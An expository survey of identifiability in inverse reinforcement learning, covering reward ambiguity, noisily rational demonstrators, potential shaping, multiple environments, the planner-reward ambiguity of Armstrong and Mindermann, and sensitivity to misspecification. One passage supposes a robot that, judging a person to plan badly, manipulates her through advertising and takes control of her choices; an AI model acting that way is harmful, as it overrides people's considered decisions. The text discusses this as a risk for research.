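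Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One is representational unidentifiability, in which different rewards describe the same preferences. For example, (3, 2, 1) and (300, 200, 100) differ only in their units, so they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with these states. Adding a constant to either reward also leaves those policies unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Amin and Singh rescale each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns both examples into (1, 0.5, 0).

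By contrast, if someone locks the kitchen, the person would go to the living room under (3, 2, 1) and to the bedroom under (3, 1, 2). Observing her in more environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, which is called experimental unidentifiability. Other environments can show how strong her preferences are. Suppose her rescaled reward is (1, *x*, 0), and she has to choose between staying in the living room for good and a gamble that gives her the kitchen for good with probability *p* and the bedroom for good otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is greater than *x*, so ten well-chosen gambles can locate *x* to within about a thousandth.

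The constant reward (1, 1, 1) fits whatever she does in any number of environments. A learner that always recognized a completely indifferent person would therefore misjudge someone with preferences who behaved the same way. Amin and Singh treat this as representational too, and require a learner to find the right reward only when it isn't constant. But mistaking a person with preferences for an indifferent one is a much worse error than getting her units wrong, and the learner can avoid it only by assuming that she has preferences.

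### A noisily rational person

People don't always take the best action. A common model supposes that they are noisily rational, which means that they take better actions more often. In the version that Cao and colleagues study, the person maximizes her reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions. Let *v*(*s*) be the long-run total she can expect from state *s*, including these bonuses, and let *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) be the chance that action *a* takes her from *s* to *s*′. Her policy is then

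π(*a*|*s*) = exp([*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*)] / λ),

where the sum is over the possible next states. When λ is close to zero she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random.

An observer who knows λ can tell how strong the demonstrator's preferences are from how reliably she chooses the better action. If every reward doubled and λ stayed the same, she would choose it more reliably. The observer needs to know λ because doubling both *R* and λ leaves her policy unchanged.

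Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a formula for the reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′).

Any reward that produces the policy π must have this form. Cao and colleagues prove the converse. Whatever number we pick as *v*(*s*) for each state, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly π.

To check this, we can put the formula for *R* back into the equation that defines the values of the states under that reward:

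exp(*V*(*s*)/λ) = Σₐ exp([*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)] / λ).

If we try *V* = *v*, each term on the right becomes π(*a*|*s*) exp(*v*(*s*)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the two sides are equal. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. The *v* we picked therefore gives the true values under the new reward, and the policy for that reward is π.

The policy therefore leaves one number undetermined for each state. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Unlimited demonstrations would let an observer estimate all 300 perfectly but provide no information about the other 100.

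### Two rooms and a locked door

Suppose the house has only a kitchen and a living room, and at each step the person can stay or switch rooms. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose she chooses each action half of the time in both rooms. The logarithm of one half is about −0.693. Picking *v* = 0 for both rooms gives a flat reward, while picking 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the living room gives a tilted one:

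| Room and action | Flat reward | Tilted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | −0.693 | −0.593 |
| Kitchen, switch | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Living room, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Living room, switch | −0.693 | −1.593 |

Under the flat reward she doesn't care which action she takes, so she chooses each one half of the time. Under the tilted reward she gets 0.9 more right away for leaving the kitchen than for staying in it. But if she stays, she starts the next step in the kitchen, which is worth 1 more than starting it in the living room, or 0.9 more after discounting. The two effects cancel, so she still chooses each action half of the time. In the living room, the immediate reward favors staying by 0.9 and the later rewards favor leaving by 0.9, so they cancel there too.

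Now someone locks the door between the rooms, so that both actions leave her where she is. Her action no longer affects her future, so only the immediate reward affects her choice. In the kitchen, a person with the flat reward still tries to switch rooms 50% of the time. With the tilted reward, the odds of trying are e^0.9 to 1, or about 2.46 to 1, so she tries about 71% of the time.

An observer could not have predicted which of these she would do, however long he had watched her with the door unlocked. A robot that only has to imitate her while the door is unlocked can use either reward.

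### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already described a way of changing a reward without changing the optimal policy. In potential shaping, we choose a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, for each state and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

−Φ(*s*₀) + γΦ(*s*₁) − γΦ(*s*₁) + γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γ²Φ(*s*₂) + …

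Everything after the first term cancels, so all trajectories from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, and the best one doesn't change.

The free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula act as a potential, with the sign reversed. In these terms, Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two rewards give a noisily rational person the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the states each action might lead to.

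The averaging explains why the locked door matters. The tilted reward gives the person 0.307 for choosing "switch" in the kitchen, which reflects where "switch" used to lead. If the reward depended instead on the room she ended up in, she would get −0.593 for either action once the door was locked, and she would choose "switch" half of the time.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) built a general classification on this kind of comparison in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each source of data, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. For each use of a reward, they work out which changes would leave the outcome the same. An ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every change that the data can't detect also makes no difference to that use. Here is how this works for four changes, with λ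 and γ fixed:

| Change to the reward | Noisily rational behavior in the same environment | Optimal policy in the same environment | Optimal policy after the transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by a positive number | Can differ | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping that depends on the state actually reached | Same | Same | Same |
| Move reward between an action's possible next states, keeping its average the same | Same | Same | Can differ |

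Skalse and colleagues call the last change S′-redistribution. It can't be detected from a noisily rational person's demonstrations in one environment, but it can lead to the wrong policy in another. Someone who only wants a good policy for the original environment can ignore it.

### Hidden tastes and anchor actions

Economists had proved much the same theorem earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the person has passing tastes that the observer can't see. The model represents these tastes as a random amount added to the reward of each action at each step, and the person always picks the action with the highest total. Kang proves that if these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the model with the entropy bonus, so an observer can't tell from the data whether she chose unpredictably or had a hidden reason each time.

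*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes identification as a problem they share. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that the reward in the economists' model is identified, again except for potential shaping.

The economists' usual remedy is to assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. In a model of when a bus company replaces its engines, for example, replacement could be the anchor if the observer already knows what a new engine costs. If the anchor action *b* has a reward of zero, the formula for the reward becomes

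*v*(*s*) = γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *b*) *v*(*s*′) − λ log π(*b*|*s*).

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have only one solution. Once the observer knows *v*, the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. It is harmless while the environment stays the same, but a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the house with two rooms, suppose an observer assumes that staying has zero reward in both. The equations give *v* ≈ 6.93 for each room, so switching also has zero reward. He predicts that she will try the locked door half the time, which is wrong if her actual reward is the tilted one. An anchor is much safer when it comes from outside the demonstrations, such as a known engine price.

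The observer could instead assume that the reward depends only on the room and not on the action. This rules out the tilted reward and leaves only constant rewards that fit her even choices. Adversarial IRL relies on a similar assumption to separate the reward from the potential. Kang finds that the method succeeds only if the transitions are also not random, the states are well enough connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches an exact optimum.

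### A second environment

An observer who also sees how the person acts when the door is locked doesn't need an anchor. If the person then tries the door from the kitchen 71% of the time, the flat reward is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two people with the same reward but different discount factors, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way.

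Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two formulas for it must agree. For each state and action,

*v*₁(*s*) − γ₁ Σ *T*₁(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*₁(*s*′) − *v*₂(*s*) + γ₂ Σ *T*₂(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*₂(*s*′) = λ log π₂(*a*|*s*) − λ log π₁(*a*|*s*).

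With *n* states, this is a system of linear equations in 2*n* unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when that is the only degree of freedom, i.e. when the coefficient matrix has rank 2*n* − 1. For the unlocked and locked houses, the rank is 3, as required.

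A second discount factor in the same environment works if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Potential shaping cancels immediate rewards against future ones at a rate set by one γ, so they no longer cancel for a person with a different γ. With the door unlocked and γ = 0.5, someone with the tilted reward would leave the kitchen about 60% of the time, while someone with the flat reward would still leave half the time. If the door were always locked, a second discount factor would reveal nothing, because neither person's actions would affect her future.

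The condition seems easy to meet when the environments have nothing special in common. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares when the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray.

But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the observer can learn the reward from a realistic number of demonstrations. Suppose the door in the second house isn't locked but sticks once in a thousand tries. The rank is still 3, but someone with the tilted reward would try to leave the kitchen about 50.002% of the time, and distinguishing this from 50% would take hundreds of millions of observations. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities could easily hide the difference too, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test with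 a margin for such errors.

A task with a known ending can replace a second environment. On the last step there are no later steps to consider, so a person with the tilted reward leaves the kitchen 71% of the time even though the door is unlocked. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in such tasks can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. Tasks of *d* + 1 steps are long enough if the transitions aren't random and the person can both stay where she starts and reach every other state within *d* moves. In the two-room house, *d* is 1, so two steps are enough.

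### What no number of experts can show

Some parts of a reward never affect behavior because they concern things the person can't influence. Suppose she enjoys rain, and we add 5 to her reward for every rainy day. Nothing she does changes the weather, so the addition doesn't change her policy, whatever the house, climate or discount factor. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present one. They prove that if such a variable exists, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant.

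An agent can often choose the right actions even when demonstrations don't determine the reward. In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid while a wind of random direction pushes it an extra step. Demonstrations from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, did not determine the reward. But the reward the researchers recovered still led to the optimal policy under winds that none of the experts had faced. More generally, the researchers prove that every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

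They found the same in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 required, but the recovered reward still predicted the firm's behavior in a far more volatile environment. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly, with not even a constant left undetermined.

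The missing part of the reward matters if someone gains control of the exogenous variable. If a landlord sets the heating, a tenant's behavior may show whether the temperature changes what she likes to drink, but it can't show how much she minds the temperature itself. A robot that later controls the thermostat would need to know how much she minds it.

### Rewards in places the person never goes

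Demonstrations do not constrain the reward in states that the person never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes this precise for tasks with a fixed number of steps, including tasks with continuous states and actions. A change to the reward preserves the distribution of a noisily rational expert's trajectories if and only if it consists of potential shaping plus changes in situations that the expert reaches with probability zero.

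With finitely many states and actions, a noisily rational person sometimes takes each available action in every state she reaches, so she eventually reaches every state that anyone could reach from the same start. A perfectly rational person leaves much more of the reward undetermined because she never makes a bad move and so never shows what happens after one.

In practice the difference may be small. With λ = 1, a person takes an action whose long-run value is 10 below the best at most once for every 22,000 times she takes the best one. A few hundred demonstrations would probably not include that action.

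Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study how quickly an observer can learn a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, when potential shaping leaves none of the weights free. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* demonstrated trajectories, and they prove that no method can do better when the transitions aren't random and the model is correct. But their measure of error gives little importance to weights that hardly affect the expert's behavior, so those weights could still be badly wrong, and they could matter a great deal in another environment.

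### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

When an observer has no optimal demonstrator and no model of how people choose, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. Each limit gives linear constraints on the reward function, much like Ng and Russell's, and the observer keeps the reward functions that satisfy all of them. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

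Kim and colleagues show when a new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. They require rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1 over all pairs of state and action. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs. A reward of 1/20 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere fits, because it makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. If a new demonstrator spends 30% of her time on other pairs, with later steps discounted, she falls short of optimal under that reward by 0.3 × 1/20 = 0.015. If the observer knows that her shortfall under the true reward is less than 0.015, he can rule that reward of 1/20 per pair out.

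A finite number of demonstrators can bring the set as close as we like to the rewards that would fit an optimal person, even if none of them is nearly optimal. Their behavior must be varied enough that every badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one person's limit. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their own bound on the error becomes as small as we like, while two standard methods stay wrong by a fixed amount. One of these methods is based on noisy rationality, and the other ranks the demonstrators.

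Constant rewards still fit, and the method depends on accurate limits. Loose limits rule out very little, while a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward. To set them, the observer needs to know roughly how much reward each person loses through her mistakes before he knows what she wants, which is especially difficult if she has biases he doesn't know about.

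## Demonstrators who make mistakes

Suppose an observer sees a woman take a cookie every time she passes an open jar, but doesn't know of any limit on how often she makes mistakes. She may love cookies, or she may want to give them up and fail every time. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but a helpful robot would keep the jar full in the first case and perhaps put the lid on in the second.

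*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is her reward function, and *p* is her planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. Her good sense, biases and mistakes are all part of the planner. A pair fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

### Every reward fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward *R*, there is a planner *p* that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so every reward fits every policy under some planner.

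More demonstrations can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in states she never reaches. In the previous section, a second house could reveal a noisily rational person's reward only because the observer knew her planner. An observer who doesn't know it can pair any reward with a planner that produces whatever she does in both houses.

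A robot that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. Its regret is how far its policy falls short of the best one, measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply Everitt and colleagues' theorem that, for any policy the robot might follow, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward.

The proof is short if every reward has an opposite. Let *M* be the largest possible regret, and suppose the policy π′ has this regret when the true reward is *R*. The best policy for *R* then earns *M* more than π′. If the robot's policy earns no more than the midpoint between them, its regret under *R* is at least *M*/2. If it earns more than the midpoint, it does at least *M*/2 worse than π′ under the opposite reward, −*R*.

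This bounds the worst case but doesn't give its probability. A robot with good reason to think −*R* very unlikely could still expect to do well. The natural place to look for such a reason is simplicity, which made it possible to teach computer programs with finitely many examples.

### Three pairs that are too simple

Suppose the woman's policy is to take a cookie if the jar is open and walk past if it is closed. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

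| Planner | Reward | Why she takes a cookie from the open jar |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The planner ignores the reward |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy prescribes, 0 for any other | Taking one scores 1 and walking past scores 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy prescribes, 0 for any other | Taking one scores −1 and walking past scores 0 |

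The same reasoning works when the jar is closed, and in every other state. But none of these pairs would help a robot serve her, because the first implies that she wants nothing, the second that everything she does is perfect, and the third that everything she does is a mistake.

A preference for simple pairs doesn't exclude them. Write *K* for Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* for some small number *a*. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, at a cost of at most *b* bits. Putting these together,

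*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

So no pair that fits, including the true one, can be more than *a* + *b* bits simpler than a degenerate pair. In an ordinary programming language, the greedy planner is little more than a loop that compares the actions' rewards, while a description of everything a person would do might take millions of bits.

The opposite reward is just as hard to exclude. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward as *p* treats its opposite. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the pair (−*p*, −*R*), which adds only two minus signs, also fits. If the woman's behavior fits a love of cookies and fairly good planning, it also fits a hatred of cookies and planning that is bad to the same degree.

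The choice of pair also affects how much a robot would interfere. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can change a person's behavior, for example through manipulative advertising. If the robot believes she plans badly for *R*, it can score better on *R* by taking control away from her. With the wrong pair, it might treat many of her considered choices as mistakes to correct.

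### Is the true pair more complicated?

Description length depends on the language used, so a contrived language could make the true pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign to have short programs. Then any language that gives the true pair a short description also gives the degenerate pairs short descriptions, because a program can build them from the true pair.

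Counting running time doesn't solve the problem either, because the indifferent planner with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still combine them, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

However, a degenerate pair that is nearly as simple as the true one may rank well below it. If a learner halves a pair's weight for each extra bit, a pair that is twenty bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. So it matters which pair is shortest, and the inequalities above don't determine which one is.

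The true pair could be the shortest if a person's behavior is hard to describe except through her goals and biases. A program that reproduces what the woman would do in millions of situations can't store a separate answer for each, but it might save space by storing what she wants and how she plans. The shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the true pair, plus a few bits to convert it into the degenerate one.

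Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the shortest pair. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that a long search for a simple theory of human rationality has failed. These reasons aren't decisive, because an intricate pair can still be the shortest description of intricate behavior. The failure to find a simple theory so far also doesn't rule one out, just as physicists' unfinished search doesn't rule out simple laws.

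We can construct degenerate theories in physics too, such as one that starts with an empty universe and has a single "law" listing every event in history. Few physicists would give up on simplicity because of it. But physicists mainly want to predict what would happen, and all the pairs that fit a complete policy make the same predictions about the person. The pairs differ in which of her actions count as mistakes, and no further experiment on her behavior can show which pair is right.

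A better argument for the conjecture is that the true pair contains information about the woman's mistakes. We can calculate from it how far each of her actions falls short of the best one, while the degenerate pairs give the same trivial answer in every state. If there is no simple way to calculate the real shortfalls from her policy, the true pair must be longer than the policy by roughly the amount of information in the shortfalls. But this argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because the shortfalls are easy to calculate from the policy if the shortest program for it already computes her actions from her goals and biases.

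It seems unlikely that a brain stores one reward function separately from the machinery for pursuing it. A compact description of a person may contain habits, drives and ideals without marking any of them as the reward. Someone would then have to decide which of these a robot should serve and which it should help the person overcome. Even if the shortest program does contain the true reward, the opposite reward remains a problem, because a planner that seeks high scores on *R* behaves exactly like one that seeks low scores on −*R*. Which of the two has the shorter program may depend on an arbitrary choice of notation.

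### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They hope a few simple ones will be enough.

Some useful assumptions are short. "People usually do better than chance at getting what they want" excludes both the anti-greedy planner and the opposite reward. But it doesn't exclude the greedy planner with a reward for following the policy, because that pair implies that the person never makes a mistake. An assumption that everyone makes some mistakes would exclude it, but not a similar pair in which her only mistake is her choice of socks on Tuesdays.

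The observer needs much more detail to get from there to something like the true pair. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call that a bias, but we wouldn't say the same of paying more for chocolate that tastes better. The behavior alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the observer needs to know how large the bias is for each person and product, as well as that it exists. They ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

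People's judgments about rationality also vary. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

An observer could try to avoid the detail with a general rule, such as "count as a mistake whatever the demonstrator would regret after thinking it over". The rule is short, but applying it takes a lot of information about her. Whether the rule is a small addition seems to depend mostly on how easily the observer can get that information.

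### Possible assumptions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences and biases together, but only from a list of biases that they specify in advance. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Suppose the woman divides the value of each reward by one plus the delay in hours. Eating a cookie is worth 6 to her immediately, and avoiding it is worth 10 two hours later, when she feels well. At four o'clock, with the jar in front of her, the cookie scores 6 and avoiding it scores 10/3, or about 3.3. At eleven in the morning, the scores for that afternoon's choice are 1 and 1.25. She therefore puts the jar on a high shelf in the morning, but takes a cookie in the afternoon if someone has left the jar within reach.

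An observer who allows for this bias can explain both actions with one set of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in such cases, repeated mistakes will mislead an observer who assumes noisy rationality. Here, that observer would count each cookie as further evidence that she wants cookies. But the observer who allows for the bias has also assumed that the undiscounted values, 6 and 10, are what she really wants. Someone who thought that people should live in the moment could fit the same data and treat her afternoon preferences as the real ones.

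Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, try to learn the planner from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this approach relies on two kinds of assumption. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, so the learner can start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to her behavior. The other is that the learner already knows her reward for some tasks. For example, if a robot knows that the woman plays a board game to win, it can learn how she plans from her moves. It must then assume that she plans the same way around the cookie jar, which seems doubtful if her problem there is temptation and her problem in the game is that she can't think far enough ahead.

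People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree, even though they face the same ambiguity as a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. A robot might learn these assumptions from examples of such judgments. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we attribute preferences in this sense to find out what people want and help them get it, not to predict them better, so improving a robot's predictions would not necessarily improve its judgments about preferences. Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice, and it is weaker between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

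**Stated preferences.** The woman could tell the robot that she wants to stop eating cookies. This would be strong evidence in ordinary life, but speaking is also behavior, and the indifferent planner can produce her words as easily as her actions. To learn from them, the robot must assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption is modest for a plain request but much larger for a questionnaire. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

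*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap between questionnaires and behavior in language models. Models told to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities took 15 standard tests of preference and played three games that set a player's own payoff against the interests of others and the environment. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict the models' choices in the games.

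The researchers also fitted preferences and decision errors together, allowing for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional random choices. This approach predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. These results are good evidence for the approach as a model of behavior, but weaker evidence that it separates preferences from errors correctly, because a different division could make the same predictions.

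Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help distinguish between pairs of goals and reasoning that produce the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she probably will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we would see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, and whether she called because the chance of winning was high or low. But we would first have to know which parts of the program stood for the cards, for Bob and for winning, and identifying those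 parts in a brain is itself a hard problem.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

None of these approaches will give a perfect model of the person, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distortion as a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means the rewards are roughly unrelated.

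*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an observer who misjudges how randomly a noisily rational person acts will get the person's reward wrong only by a positive factor, which doesn't change how the reward ranks behaviors. The factor can still matter to a learner that uses the reward to decide how randomly to act. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far the person falls short by the learner's standard. This bound grows with the square of the mismatch in noise level, so a 20% error allows four times as much loss as a 10% error.

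Errors about the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose a person can walk from the door to the table directly or through the pantry. The observer assumes that her γ is 0.9, but it is actually 0.89. Take any reward that fits her behavior under the observer's assumption. Add 0.9*x* to the reward for entering the pantry, and subtract *x* from the reward for the next step, from the pantry to the table. This is potential shaping for γ = 0.9, so the new reward fits just as well. With her actual γ, the pantry route gains 0.9*x* − 0.89*x* = 0.01*x*. If *x* is 1,000, that is 10 points, which could easily reverse her preference between the routes.

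A smaller error in γ only requires a larger *x*. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in γ makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

They prove the same for errors about where actions lead. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a grid whose floor may be slippery. When it is, an attempted step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each of these three moves, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so behavior on the slippery floor can't distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favors going right and the second penalizes it.

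Small errors about the policy can also hide large differences in reward. With a noise level of 1, someone who gets 0.004 more reward from tea than from coffee chooses tea 50.1% of the time. If she gets 0.004 less, she chooses it 49.9% of the time. Almost any error in the observed policy could make one of these opposite preferences look like the other. Someone so nearly indifferent loses little if a robot brings her the wrong drink. But requiring rewards to be large doesn't remove the problem, because nearly all of a large reward may consist of parts that don't affect behavior.

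These are worst cases, and the pantry example needs rewards of about 1,000 that almost cancel out. A learner that considered only small or simple rewards would never infer such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true reward is still among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. The two results are compatible, because the conditions may well hold if the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few familiar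 features, but not if the observer allows any reward function.

Assuming that people are roughly rational can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system with 360 million parameters that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. People probably make few large mistakes on their usual routes, and a bad recommendation delays them by only a few minutes. In many of the decisions where people might most want a robot's help, large mistakes are more common and bad recommendations do more harm.

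### Demonstrators who are still learning or mistaken

A person's mistakes can also change as she gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone find out what she likes, for example by trying different kinds of film. How much the observer can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns.

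If he knows only that her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero, he can learn which option is best for her. In the simplest case, where the situation never changes, he can predict that the best option is whatever she chose last, and his total loss will be at most slightly more than hers. But he can't learn the rest of her reward. Someone who has settled on thrillers may find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and her choices will look the same either way. The researchers prove that for any method of inferring the reward, there are learners for whom the error never shrinks.

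The observer can learn more if her choices become noisily rational as her estimates of the rewards improve. If she ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and the observer knows the noise level is 1, he can work out that thrillers are worth about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more to her. The researchers prove that the average error in his reward estimates then shrinks toward zero, except that he can't determine a constant added to every reward.

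A person may also apply her own standards correctly but be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes feedback from such a person when the observer has a model of her beliefs. Her feedback determines the true scores if any change in the reward that would alter those scores would also alter her feedback. The observer again needs to know in advance where her errors come from.

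### Values that no actual choice reveals

Even two perfectly rational people can make all the same choices and want different things. Suppose Alice and Bob both like fish pie 4 points more than lentil soup, before considering the suffering of fish. Alice isn't sure whether that suffering matters. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she would decide after more reflection that it does, in which case she would subtract 10 points from the pie. On average, the pie is still ahead by 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1 point. Bob has finished reflecting and subtracts 3 points for the suffering, so the pie is also 1 point ahead for him.

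They will agree about every other meal too, as long as Alice learns nothing new about her values and the costs stay in the same proportion. But suppose a robot could work out that Alice would decide the suffering does matter. To give her what she wants, it should then serve her soup, which would be 6 points better, but it should still serve Bob the pie.

An observer could tell Alice and Bob apart if Alice had a chance to learn more. She might pay for a book on the ethics of eating fish, which would be useless to Bob. The observer could also see how each of them responded to a persuasive argument. This ambiguity remains only if no such situation arises, whereas the ambiguity between planners and rewards remains even when the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

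## Choosing demonstrations to teach a reward, and testing what was learned

A teacher who knows her own reward and always acts optimally can avoid many of these problems if the learner knows that she acts optimally. She still can't reveal her exact reward, but she can rule out every reward that leads to different behavior, and well-chosen demonstrations can do this quickly.

### A starting cell that teaches everything

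Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells. An agent moves up, down, left or right, and its trip ends in the top left cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | white (end) | grey | white |
| Bottom | white | white | white |

The reward of a cell depends only on its color, so a reward consists of two weights, *w*_white and *w*_grey. Suppose that the teacher loses 1 point in a white cell and 3 in a grey one, and that γ is 0.9. From the top right, she would lose 4.51 points on the short route through the grey cell and 4.10 on the long way around, so she takes the longer route.

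The behavioral equivalence class of a policy is the set of rewards for which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe this set. To write them in terms of features, let μ(*s*, *a*) list the discounted amount of each feature that the teacher can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and follows her policy afterward. The weights *w* are in the class if, in every state *s*, for every action *a* that she might take there and every alternative *b*,

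*w* · (μ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0.

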